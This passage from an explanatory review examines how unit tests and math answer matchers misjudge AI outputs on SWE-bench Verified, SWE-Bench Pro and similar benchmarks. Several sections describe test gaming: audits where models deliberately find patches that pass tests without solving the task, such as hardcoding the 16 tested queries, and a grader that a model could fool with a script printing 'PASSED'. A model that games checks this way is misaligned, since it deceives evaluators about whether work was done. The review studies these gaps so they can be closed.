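| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 61.8% | 5 → 6 |

All 30 systems changed position. The original top five were within 2.4 points of each other, or 12 tasks out of 500, so a change to a few dozen tasks could easily reorder them. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. The leaderboard still separated strong systems from weak ones fairly well, but its order among systems with similar scores meant little.

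In the PatchDiff study, one system led another by 7.2 points, but removing every patch that behaved differently from the reference cut the lead to 2.2 points. Some of the removed patches were probably correct.

Unit tests for harder tasks also accept wrong programs. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, the best system scored only 45.89% when Yu and colleagues collected their data. When they strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, scores on those tasks fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

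### When a model looks for the gap

The patches in these studies came from systems that were trying to solve the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead had a model deliberately look for patches that pass the tests without solving the task. The rate is the share of tasks for which the model found at least one passing patch that behaves differently from the reference when both are run.

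When Claude Sonnet 4 searched for such patches, the tests for 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted one. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the searching model as well as the tests, and a better model would presumably find more. The tasks came from the start of the dataset and from only two projects, so the rate could be different on other tasks.

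Here too, a patch can behave differently without being wrong. Rajan separately counted the tasks where the two patches differed on an input mentioned in the task description, which is better evidence of a real failure. By that count, the rates fall to 8.2% for the weaker model and 21.8% for the stronger.

Gaps in the tests that a deliberate search can find may rarely let wrong programs pass when a system is honestly trying to solve the task. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, a model looking for gaps found them in 9 of 112 tasks. But when Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard, a language model judged only 12 of them (0.9%) wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, 4 of 142 passing attempts (2.8%) were judged wrong. These rates are far below those for SWE-bench Verified, although part of the difference may come from how the studies decided what was wrong.

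Rajan also checked patches that had already been used for training. SWE-agent-LM-32B is an open coding model trained on trajectories, which are records of another agent's work, whose final patch passed the tests. Of 873 such patches whose text differed from the reference patch, 60.7% behaved differently from it on some input, but only 19.4% did so on an input that the task described. A language model reviewed this smaller group and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. It considered most of the others harmless because they differed in things like the order or formatting of the output.

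The last of these steps is the least certain. A different model, which didn't see the first review, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate is 6.4% counting only those both reviewers marked wrong, and 10.5% counting those either did. Both reviewers were Claude models, and no person labelled any of the cases. For a second training set, built from the R2E-Gym collection, the first reviewer judged 5.4% of 485 patches wrong.

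### Would the project accept the patch?

A patch can do everything the task asked and still be something no project would want. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it into "main" makes it part of the official version. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what gets merged, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told whether a person or a model had written them. Even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

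That adjustment is large because the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written reference patches, all of which the projects had originally merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

This treats a maintainer as a checker that wrongly rejects 32% of good patches but never accepts a bad one. If maintainers also approved, say, 10% of bad patches, an approval rate of 34% would mean only about 41% of the patches were good. On the other hand, the models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems.

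The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for instance because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who only wants working code would count the first two groups as false positives, while someone who wants code that a project can keep would count all three. So the finding that about half would not be merged doesn't tell us how many of the patches that passed the tests fail to work.

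The mix of reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. The main change with Claude 4 Opus was that patches which would previously have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for poor quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Claude models.

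Judging success by maintainers' decisions instead of tests greatly changes estimates of what models can do. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths. The second figure also leaves out the adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

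## How often do unit tests reject correct programs, and do repairs help?

Suppose a task is to write a function that removes repeated values from a list, and the task author's solution happens to return the remaining values in ascending order. The author runs it on `[3, 1, 3]`, gets `[1, 3]` and writes a test that requires exactly that output. Another program keeps the values in their original order and returns `[3, 1]`. This program is correct because the task doesn't specify an order, but it fails the test.

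SWE-bench and its successors are prone to this kind of false negative because their tests come from the change that fixed the original bug. The developers could see that fix's code when they wrote the tests to confirm it worked, and they had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct fix.

### Tests that require more than the task states

Some tests use a name that the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report (pylint-4551) is a request for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about a variable's type. The developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function, or without a new function, gets an import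 error before any test in the file can run.

Other tests check behaviour outside the task description. In sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the bug report, it misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this and two other reported problems in one change, which also made the function work when p is not prime. SWE-bench took the task description from that one bug report but the tests from the whole change. OpenAI found that models often fix the described problem but fail the tests for the other two.

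Many tasks also have several valid outputs. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a Django task in which a date form crashes if somebody submits an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. In another Django task, the reference patch stores a length limit as the number 255. Patches that store it as the text "255" produce the same web page but fail because the test checks the stored value.

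A test can contradict the task. In pylint-4661, a user asks for Pylint to store its data in the folder that a published standard prescribes, and names the folder. The test requires a different folder, and none of the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified passes it.

The same faults occur in training tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a program's help text omits an option. The reward depends on one test, which calls `usage()` and requires it to return the help text, but the existing function prints the text instead. A language model checking the task added the missing option to the printed text, confirmed that users would now see it, and got a reward of 0.

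### Flaky tests and faulty graders

A correct program can also fail a fair test if the test is flaky or the grader breaks down. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. Even rare flakiness adds up over a whole suite. If each of 40 tests fails at random once in 500 runs, a correct program fails the suite 7.7% of the time.

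Rerunning the suite can reduce false negatives, but as with any combination of checks, it can also increase false positives. If the grader accepts a program that passes any of three runs, and the random failures are independent, the false-negative rate in this example falls to 0.05%, but a wrong program that passes one run in ten is accepted 27% of the time. Reruns don't help when the cause persists, such as when the machine is overloaded during all three runs. *REAP* (2026) describes a benchmark-building system that first makes warm-up runs to absorb temporary infrastructure failures, then relies on a final run.

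Ding and colleagues measured how often such things change a verdict. They re-ran each of 1,929 recorded evaluations of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified six times, and in 23 (1.2%) every new run contradicted the recorded verdict. Rebuilding the software environments changed 0.83% of the verdicts. Some of these changes were from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. For SWE-Bench Pro, they re-ran 112 patches that the official evaluation had rejected, and nine passed every time. They did not determine why, so some of the nine may be wrong patches that the tests are too weak to catch.

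*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists many grader faults found while revising that benchmark. For tasks in the programming language Go, the grader ran the entire project's tests, and some runs exceeded the time limit or ran out of memory. Under another setting, the grader started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file, then crashed and reported that no tests had run. One task needed security software missing from the container, so the grader skipped the test and scored it as a failure. In 16 tasks, the list of required tests named a whole file, so an unrelated flaky test in that file could make a correct patch fail.

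Some of these faults depend on the steps the model took to reach its answer. In a task from the project flipt, any correct patch also has to update an example settings file. The benchmark's tests come as a patch that edits the same file, and the two edits conflicted. The grader therefore could not install the tests and recorded a failure. This happened in 44 runs by two models.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

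OpenAI had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. By early 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, so it selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

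They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551 | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the task doesn't describe, as in sympy-18199 | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, though people often quote it as if it described the whole benchmark. It isn't representative, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not pass consistently. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If the audit's judgements are right, this is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 consistently passed the tests for those tasks, so they can be satisfied, but they may still reject some correct solutions that o3 didn't happen to write.

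The 16.4% is a share of tasks, not a false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected. A faulty task's tests might reject nearly every correct solution or only an unusual one. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to pass. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

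### Passing from memory

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and then implemented it.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so models have probably been trained on the original fixes and the release notes announcing them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the reference patch when given part of one sentence from a bug report.

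A solver working only from the description cannot know that a function must be called `get_annotation`, but a model that has memorised the original fix will probably use that name. A test that rejects most correct solutions may therefore accept the memorised one, in which case the checker's errors favour whichever model was trained on more of the benchmark. Suppose two equally capable models each solve 80% of the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty. If one also passes 31 of the faulty tasks from memory and the other passes none, their scores are about 73% and 67%.

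Aggarwal and Hu note that a model could also pass a faulty test by guessing the missing detail or inferring it from the surrounding code, so a pass doesn't prove that the model memorized it. They suggest separating recall from inference by asking models for such details with and without access to the project.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that also covered SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on that benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

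An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two groups then reviewed these tasks. In the first, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This group found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

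The "broken" tasks include some with low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass rather than reject correct ones. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share judged broken is about 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agents, so the two groups differed mainly over how many tasks had weak tests. The remaining broken tasks have overly strict tests, descriptions that omit something the tests require, or misleading descriptions.

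OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not the verdict on each task. So other researchers cannot check the verdicts or recalculate scores without the faulty tasks.

### How many correct patches fail?

Aggarwal and Hu tried to find overly strict tests without human reviewers. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted the tests as too strict only if both models answered no. On tasks classified by earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests, though most of the tasks were clear cases.

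The two models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The first figure is compatible with OpenAI's minimum of 16.4%, particularly since a task is flagged if even one reasonable fix fails. The second is less certain because no SWE-Bench Pro tasks were known to be sound, so false alarms could not be measured on that benchmark.

Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags on SWE-bench Verified by running code. They had a model loosen the tests of each flagged task and re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. More patches will pass looser tests whether or not the original tests were unfair, so they also made the model loosen the tests of unflagged tasks. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches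 they inspected missed a related case that the original tests had rightly covered.

If all the newly accepted patches are correct, each of the 30 leading systems solved another 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks. If the patches that passed originally were correct too, the tests had been rejecting 8% to 14% of each system's correct patches. These percentages are rough, because some of the new passes will be wrong, as the unflagged tasks suggest, and many of the original passes were wrong too.

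### How engineers repaired SWE-Bench Pro

The largest documented repair is SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues released in October 2026. After two earlier rounds of corrections, they ran two audits with AI agents. In the first, an agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, and a human auditor reviewed the results. In the second, four combinations of model and software attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the solver or the task caused each failure. The second audit found 39 faulty-looking tasks that the first had missed. Some faults show up only when a capable solver writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

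Software engineers decided what to do with each of the 200 tasks that the audits flagged. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions left out, the engineers added that behaviour to the instructions rather than loosening the test, but did not say how the reference patch achieved it. If the test itself was faulty, for instance because it checked incidental details of the developers' code, they set the task aside. Of the 200 tasks, they edited 68, left 43 unchanged and excluded 89 from the release.

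To check each rewritten set of instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is much better evidence than running the reference patch, which passes because the developers wrote the tests for it. But it is only one solution, and if the tests reject a fifth of all reasonable solutions, a single solution will still pass four times out of five.

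The team also moved grading out of the container that the model had just used, where a model could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. The new grader saves the model's changes as a patch, applies them to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there, which removes this source of false positives. The team fixed the collisions in the flipt task separately, by resetting the files that the tests need.

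In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours, and the project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | rejects correct patches |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | rejects correct patches |
| Grader or environment | 228 | 19 | rejects correct patches |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | makes the task too easy |
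| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | accepts wrong patches |
| Other | 15 | 6 | varies |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but they weren't necessarily all unfair. Nearly half had changes only to grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests. The first two rows total 156 tasks, or 21%, which is close to OpenAI's figures once tasks with weak tests are left out.

On the 642 tasks that remain, the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 99.4%, and the lowest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. Some of the gain over earlier scores comes from correcting the checker. In the flipt task, for example, a patch that used to fail now passes unchanged. In other tasks, the instructions now also state details that the solver previously had to guess. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been passed by any system before the repair, which suggests that the missing details mattered.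 The 89 discarded tasks no longer lower any system's score, and a model may still remember the original fixes. So the rise from about 80% to 99% doesn't show how many correct patches the old tests rejected.

The repair did far less to stop wrong patches from passing. The engineers discarded 33 tasks with weak tests but added only one new check to the tests for the tasks they kept. In a later audit, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 search for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 of the 642 tasks, once with only the information a solver gets and once with the tests in view. On 23 tasks, it found a patch that passed the task's tests but failed an additional test that the reference patch passed. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite search queries in general but instead contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was a security option that rejected only the two arguments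 used in the tests. On 35 more tasks, Rajan could not tell whether the passing patch was correct. Because the model was searching for wrong patches, 23% is not the share of ordinary passes that are wrong.

### When language models write the new tests

Writing new tests by hand would take many more hours, so researchers often ask a language model to do it. Rajan measured how well this works on SWE-bench Verified by having a model write tests to block known wrong patches. Each test first had to pass on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Rajan examined six of these and found an ordinary mistake in each. One required a function to decode special characters in web text, but the function is meant to encode them. Without the check against the reference patch, tests like these would reject correct solutions.

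A second model then judged whether each test would block the wrong patch it was aimed at, and Rajan ran the tests to check its verdicts. Of the 61 favourable verdicts that could be checked, 30 were wrong. In 14 of the 30, the test failed on the reference patch, and in the other 16 it passed on both patches, so it did not block the wrong one. When the judge saw only tests that had passed on the reference patch, it was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases. In the run without that first check, the judge reported that 7 of 8 weak tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed one of those repairs.

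These are small numbers from one family of models, but other evidence also gives reason for caution. Rajan cites a study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. Model-written tests may also be flakier. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that an automatic scan marked 43.5% of tests written by coding agents as possibly flaky, compared with 30.1% of those written by people, mainly because the agents' tests handled random values and file access poorly. The scan only identifies candidates, many of which may be stable in practice.

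Models can write usable tests when a program checks the results. In a later project, Rajan ran model-written tests and kept only those that passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong patch. This produced a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a training set.

### What a stricter test gains and loses

Requiring a new test to pass on the reference patch and fail on a known wrong patch ensures that the test runs, that it doesn't reject the reference patch, and that it catches at least one error. It provides no assurance about other correct patches, or about other wrong ones. The function that removes repeated values shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a wrong patch returns the list unchanged, and somebody proposes three tests to catch it:

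```python
assert distinct([3, 1, 3]) == [1, 3]
assert set(distinct([3, 1, 3])) == {1, 3}
assert sorted(distinct([3, 1, 3])) == [1, 3]
```

The first test meets the requirement because it passes on the reference solution and fails on the wrong patch, but it also rejects the correct answer `[3, 1]`. The second compares sets, which ignore both order and repeats, so it accepts the wrong patch. The third accepts either order and still rejects the repeated 3, but it would accept a program that removes only one repeat, because its input contains only one.

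Yu and colleagues required every model-written test to pass on the reference patch, and they had a model find and rewrite tests that depended on that patch's details. When the researchers inspected the results by hand, they still found the 53 tasks with overly strict tests. They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches rejected, which the inspection did not measure.

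Loosening a test can make it accept incorrect programs. For pylint-4661, where the original test expected the wrong folder, Aggarwal and Hu's model wrote a test that accepts almost any folder with "pylint" in its path. The new test accepts the folder the user asked for, but it would also accept a temporary folder that nobody asked for.

The choice of tests can change a score substantially. The leading system in Yu and colleagues' study fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under their stricter tests, and would reach 87.8% with Aggarwal and Hu's looser ones. Neither new figure is a corrected score, because Yu and colleagues looked mainly for wrong patches that pass, while Aggarwal and Hu looked mainly for correct patches that fail.

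Whether it is worse to accept wrong patches or reject correct ones depends on how the tests are used. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patches are correct, and the tests accept 30% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the correct ones. They accept 820 patches, of which 92.7% are correct. A stricter suite might accept only 10% of the wrong patches but reject 15% of the correct ones. It accepts 700, of which 97.1% are correct. Someone collecting good patches would probably prefer the stricter suite, but it is a worse benchmark. The true score is 80%, and the stricter suite gives 70% while the original gives 82%.

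To keep a stricter suite from rejecting more correct programs, its author needs correct solutions that differ from the reference. Aggarwal and Hu required every loosened test to accept the patches that had passed the original tests. Yu and colleagues had a model write variants of the reference patch, used a majority vote of three models to decide which behaved the same as the reference, and loosened any new test that rejected those. But the variants may share the reference patch's unstated choices. If every variant of the function above still sorts its output, the first of the three tests will accept them all, so it won't be loosened.

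## Why do answer matchers reject correct mathematical answers?

Strict unit tests reject programs that differ from the reference in ways the task allows. An answer matcher can likewise reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference, even by one character. Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, the fraction 1/2 written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that many datasets use to store mathematical answers. A model's response ends with "so the probability is `\boxed{0.5}`". Prompts often ask for the `\boxed` command, which draws a frame around the final answer, so that a program can easily find the answer.

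### From response to verdict

The checker first has to find the answer in the response. Math-Verify, an open-source answer matcher from the company Hugging Face, tries a list of search patterns, from most specific to most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the matcher tries the last match first, according to the manual on the *Math-Verify* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In this response, Math-Verify finds "0.5".

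The checker then strips formatting that doesn't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, and parses the rest, turning the text into an object that a computer algebra system can calculate with. For example, "0.5" becomes a decimal number and `\frac{1}{2}` becomes 1 divided by 2.

Finally, the checker compares the two answers and accepts the response because they are numerically equal, even though they are written differently. Answers that contain variables may need a symbolic comparison, in which the algebra system subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero.

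A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. The examples below come from Xin's audit, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) and *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The coin example illustrates text comparison.

| Step | Reference | Correct answer | Why a checker may reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | 5 | he has `\boxed{5}` cars | it looks only for a fixed phrase, not for a box |
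| Strip formatting | `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | it leaves the full stop in place |
| Strip formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 | it keeps the unit on one side only |
| Parse | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | the same | its parser can't read intervals |
| Compare as text | `\frac{1}{2}` | 0.5 | the characters differ |
| Compare as numbers | 1/3 | 0.333333 | it allows no rounding |
| Compare symbolically | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | it treats a set as an ordered list |
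| Compare symbolically | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | it can't match an interval with an inequality |

Some of these rejections are deliberate. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. The developers chose this default because many tasks ask a model to solve an inequality, and a checker that accepted inequalities as answers could reward a model for copying the question.

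The manual also recommends stricter settings when the verdict is used as a training reward. Math-Verify can repair faulty LaTeX, for instance by reading `frac13` as 1/3, but the manual advises turning this off for malformed operators so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX. A response that passes on a benchmark may therefore receive no reward in training.

### What extraction does to a score

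Extraction errors depend on how a model writes, so models that are equally good at mathematics can get different scores. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the problems, and the checker only extracts answers that follow the phrase "Final answer is". If one model uses the phrase in 95% of its responses and the other in 50%, whether or not the answer is right, they score 57% and 30%.

Until 2025, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models, rejected correct mathematical answers that weren't in the required format. A response had to end with a sentence that began "Final answer is" and finished "I hope it is correct". The prompt showed this format in five worked examples. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user called ChuckMcSneed asked why that model did so much worse at mathematics than related models. The maintainers replied that it wasn't following the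 format, and that even correct answers didn't count without it.

In February 2025, Hugging Face announced that it had re-scored all 3,751 models with Math-Verify. On 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH, the average score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. Math-Verify also parses and compares answers better than the old program, so better extraction explains only part of the average gain. But Hugging Face attributes DeepSeek's gain to extraction, because these models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old program couldn't read. The changes of up to 10 points in *Tulu 3* came from extraction alone.

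The old scores were misleading as a measure of mathematical ability, though a developer whose software needs answers in a fixed format could reasonably count a missing phrase as a failure.

Looking for boxed answers doesn't prevent every extraction error. If a model wrote `\boxed{1}` and then corrected it to `\boxed{2}`, versions of Math-Verify before 0.4.1 extracted the pair 1, 2, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* searches only the last 300 characters of a response for an answer. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, has 159 characters. But if a model adds a long explanation after the right answer, the code may discard the answer.

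### Proving an error without a judge

Measuring how often a matcher rejects correct answers normally requires someone to decide which answers are correct. Xin avoided this with metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right output. Researchers usually apply it to models, but Xin applied it to checkers. If the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`, the same text followed by a full stop is also correct, because the full stop has no mathematical meaning, so rejecting it is a proven false negative. If a rewrite changes the meaning, for example by adding 1, a matcher that accepts it has produced a proven false positive.

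Xin started with 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. The other 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. Using 43 kinds of rewrite and four checker configurations, Xin obtained 307,420 verdicts. Xin scored each configuration only on forms that, in Xin's judgement, it was meant to handle. The table covers the rewrites among these that preserve meaning.

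| Configuration | Rewrites | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Largest group of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-step checker (text, number, algebra) | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% | spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
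| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% | spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as acceptance on identical inputs, but the configurations were scored on different numbers of rewrites. The text normaliser scored highest partly because its score leaves out 2,696 rewrites, all sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected all of them. If all four configurations were scored on the same 31,266 rewrites, Xin's figures imply that acceptance would still vary widely, from about 42% to 87%. Xin also reports that the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of these rewrites, but this count includes 8,313 in forms that the plain-expression configuration wasn't meant to read.

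Removing the 2,000 synthetic answers changes the range to between 57.5% and 88.3%, and the three-step checker moves narrowly ahead of the text normaliser.

Xin concludes that most failures come from poor tidying of text rather than difficult mathematics. Both Math-Verify configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or new line followed. The 93.0% figure partly reflects the choice of rewrites, since half of those given to the LaTeX configuration changed only spaces or punctuation. But the weakness is real, because the configuration rejected 37.2% of these and only about 2.8% of all the others. It also rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, but there were only 634 of them, so they hardly affected the total. The text normaliser rejected just 4.4% of the space and punctuation rewrites, which suggests this kind of error is fairly easy to fix.

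These figures don't show how many correct responses a benchmark rejects, because models use some of the rewritten forms more often than others. For example, a model that never ends its answers with a full stop would not trigger the most common error.

The results also may not apply to Math-Verify as people normally use it. Xin calls the LaTeX-only configuration the default, but according to the manual, the default uses both kinds of extraction together. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* also applies both to a model's responses. One kind may find an answer that the other misses, so the combination could accept more correct answers than either configuration Xin tested.

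### When a tolerance is too loose

The rule that lets 0.333333 match 1/3 can also let wrong answers through. The three-step checker has a relative tolerance of 0.0001, so it accepts an answer *a* for a reference *r* if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*r*|.

The matcher's tolerance grows with the reference answer *r*, so it accepted off-by-one answers only when *r* was large. If *r* is a million, it accepts any answer within 100 of *r*.

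In Xin's off-by-one test, 206 of the 1,287 references were 10,000 or more, which gives the overall acceptance rate of 16.0%. The rate depends entirely on the problems in the dataset. It would be zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Other checkers have much tighter tolerances. The default in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* is one part in a billion. This tolerance rejects an answer that is off by one unless the reference is about a billion or more, but it also rejects 0.333333 for 1/3, because the two differ by one part in a million. A checker can avoid this trade-off for whole-number references by requiring an exact match and allowing rounding only for other references.

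### When the checker returns no verdict

Every time the three-step checker failed on a correct rewrite, the cause was a parsing error that left it without a verdict. It returned no verdict on any rewritten set or unreduced fraction. Recording these crashes as rejections creates false negatives. As Xin points out, it can also make a checker look more accurate than it is, because crashes on wrong answers count as correct rejections. For example, a checker that crashed on every response would have a false-positive rate of zero.

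Software often reports a failed check in the same way as a wrong answer. *math rubric* documents a reward function, based on Math-Verify, that gives a score of 0.0 both for a wrong answer and for a check that exceeds the time limit, which is five seconds by default. Math-Verify itself passes on its internal errors only if the user turns on an option introduced in version 0.8.0. Otherwise it logs them at a level that most programs hide, so the user presumably sees an ordinary rejection. Some of Math-Verify's rejections in Xin's results may therefore have been parsing failures, even though it appeared to return a verdict every time.

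A checker can instead report errors separately from incorrect answers. The Math-Verify wrapper in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns a separate error status when, for example, the reference answer is missing. A developer can then count the errors and decide whether to try another checker or leave those responses out.

### How many rejections are mistakes?

Xu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model write four responses to each of the over 250,000 problems in a version of Big-Math, and graded them with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based matcher. The matcher rejected the boxed answers in about 226,000 responses. Two language models compared each of these answers with the reference, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked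 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. They didn't report a similar check of the other rejections, so they may have missed some correct answers.

*TinyV* found that 38.5% of the checker's rejections were mistaken, using the definition FN / (FN + TN) in the body of the paper. The abstract is easy to misread because it says that over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives. The false-negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), also depends on how many responses the checker accepts. The table shows this for 1,000 responses, assuming that every accepted one is correct.

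| Accepted | Rejected | Rejected but correct (38.5%) | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | about 39 | 4.1% |
| 600 | 400 | 154 | 20.4% |
| 200 | 800 | 308 | 60.6% |

By a rough minimum estimate, the matcher rejected about 10% of the correct responses in Xu and colleagues' data, which had four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total. If all 774,000 responses outside the audit had been accepted and correct, the matcher would have rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct responses, or 10.1%. The true rate is probably higher, because some of the 774,000 may have had no boxed answer or a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

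The mistaken rejections were unevenly spread. For problems from CN_K12, one of the sources in Big-Math, more than half of the rejections were mistaken. Of the 95,000 problems with at least one rejected response, 40,000 had at least one mistaken rejection. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that checker failures tend to cluster among responses to the same problem, though part of this may reflect how hard the problem is. If the reference answer has an awkward form, rewording the response may not help.

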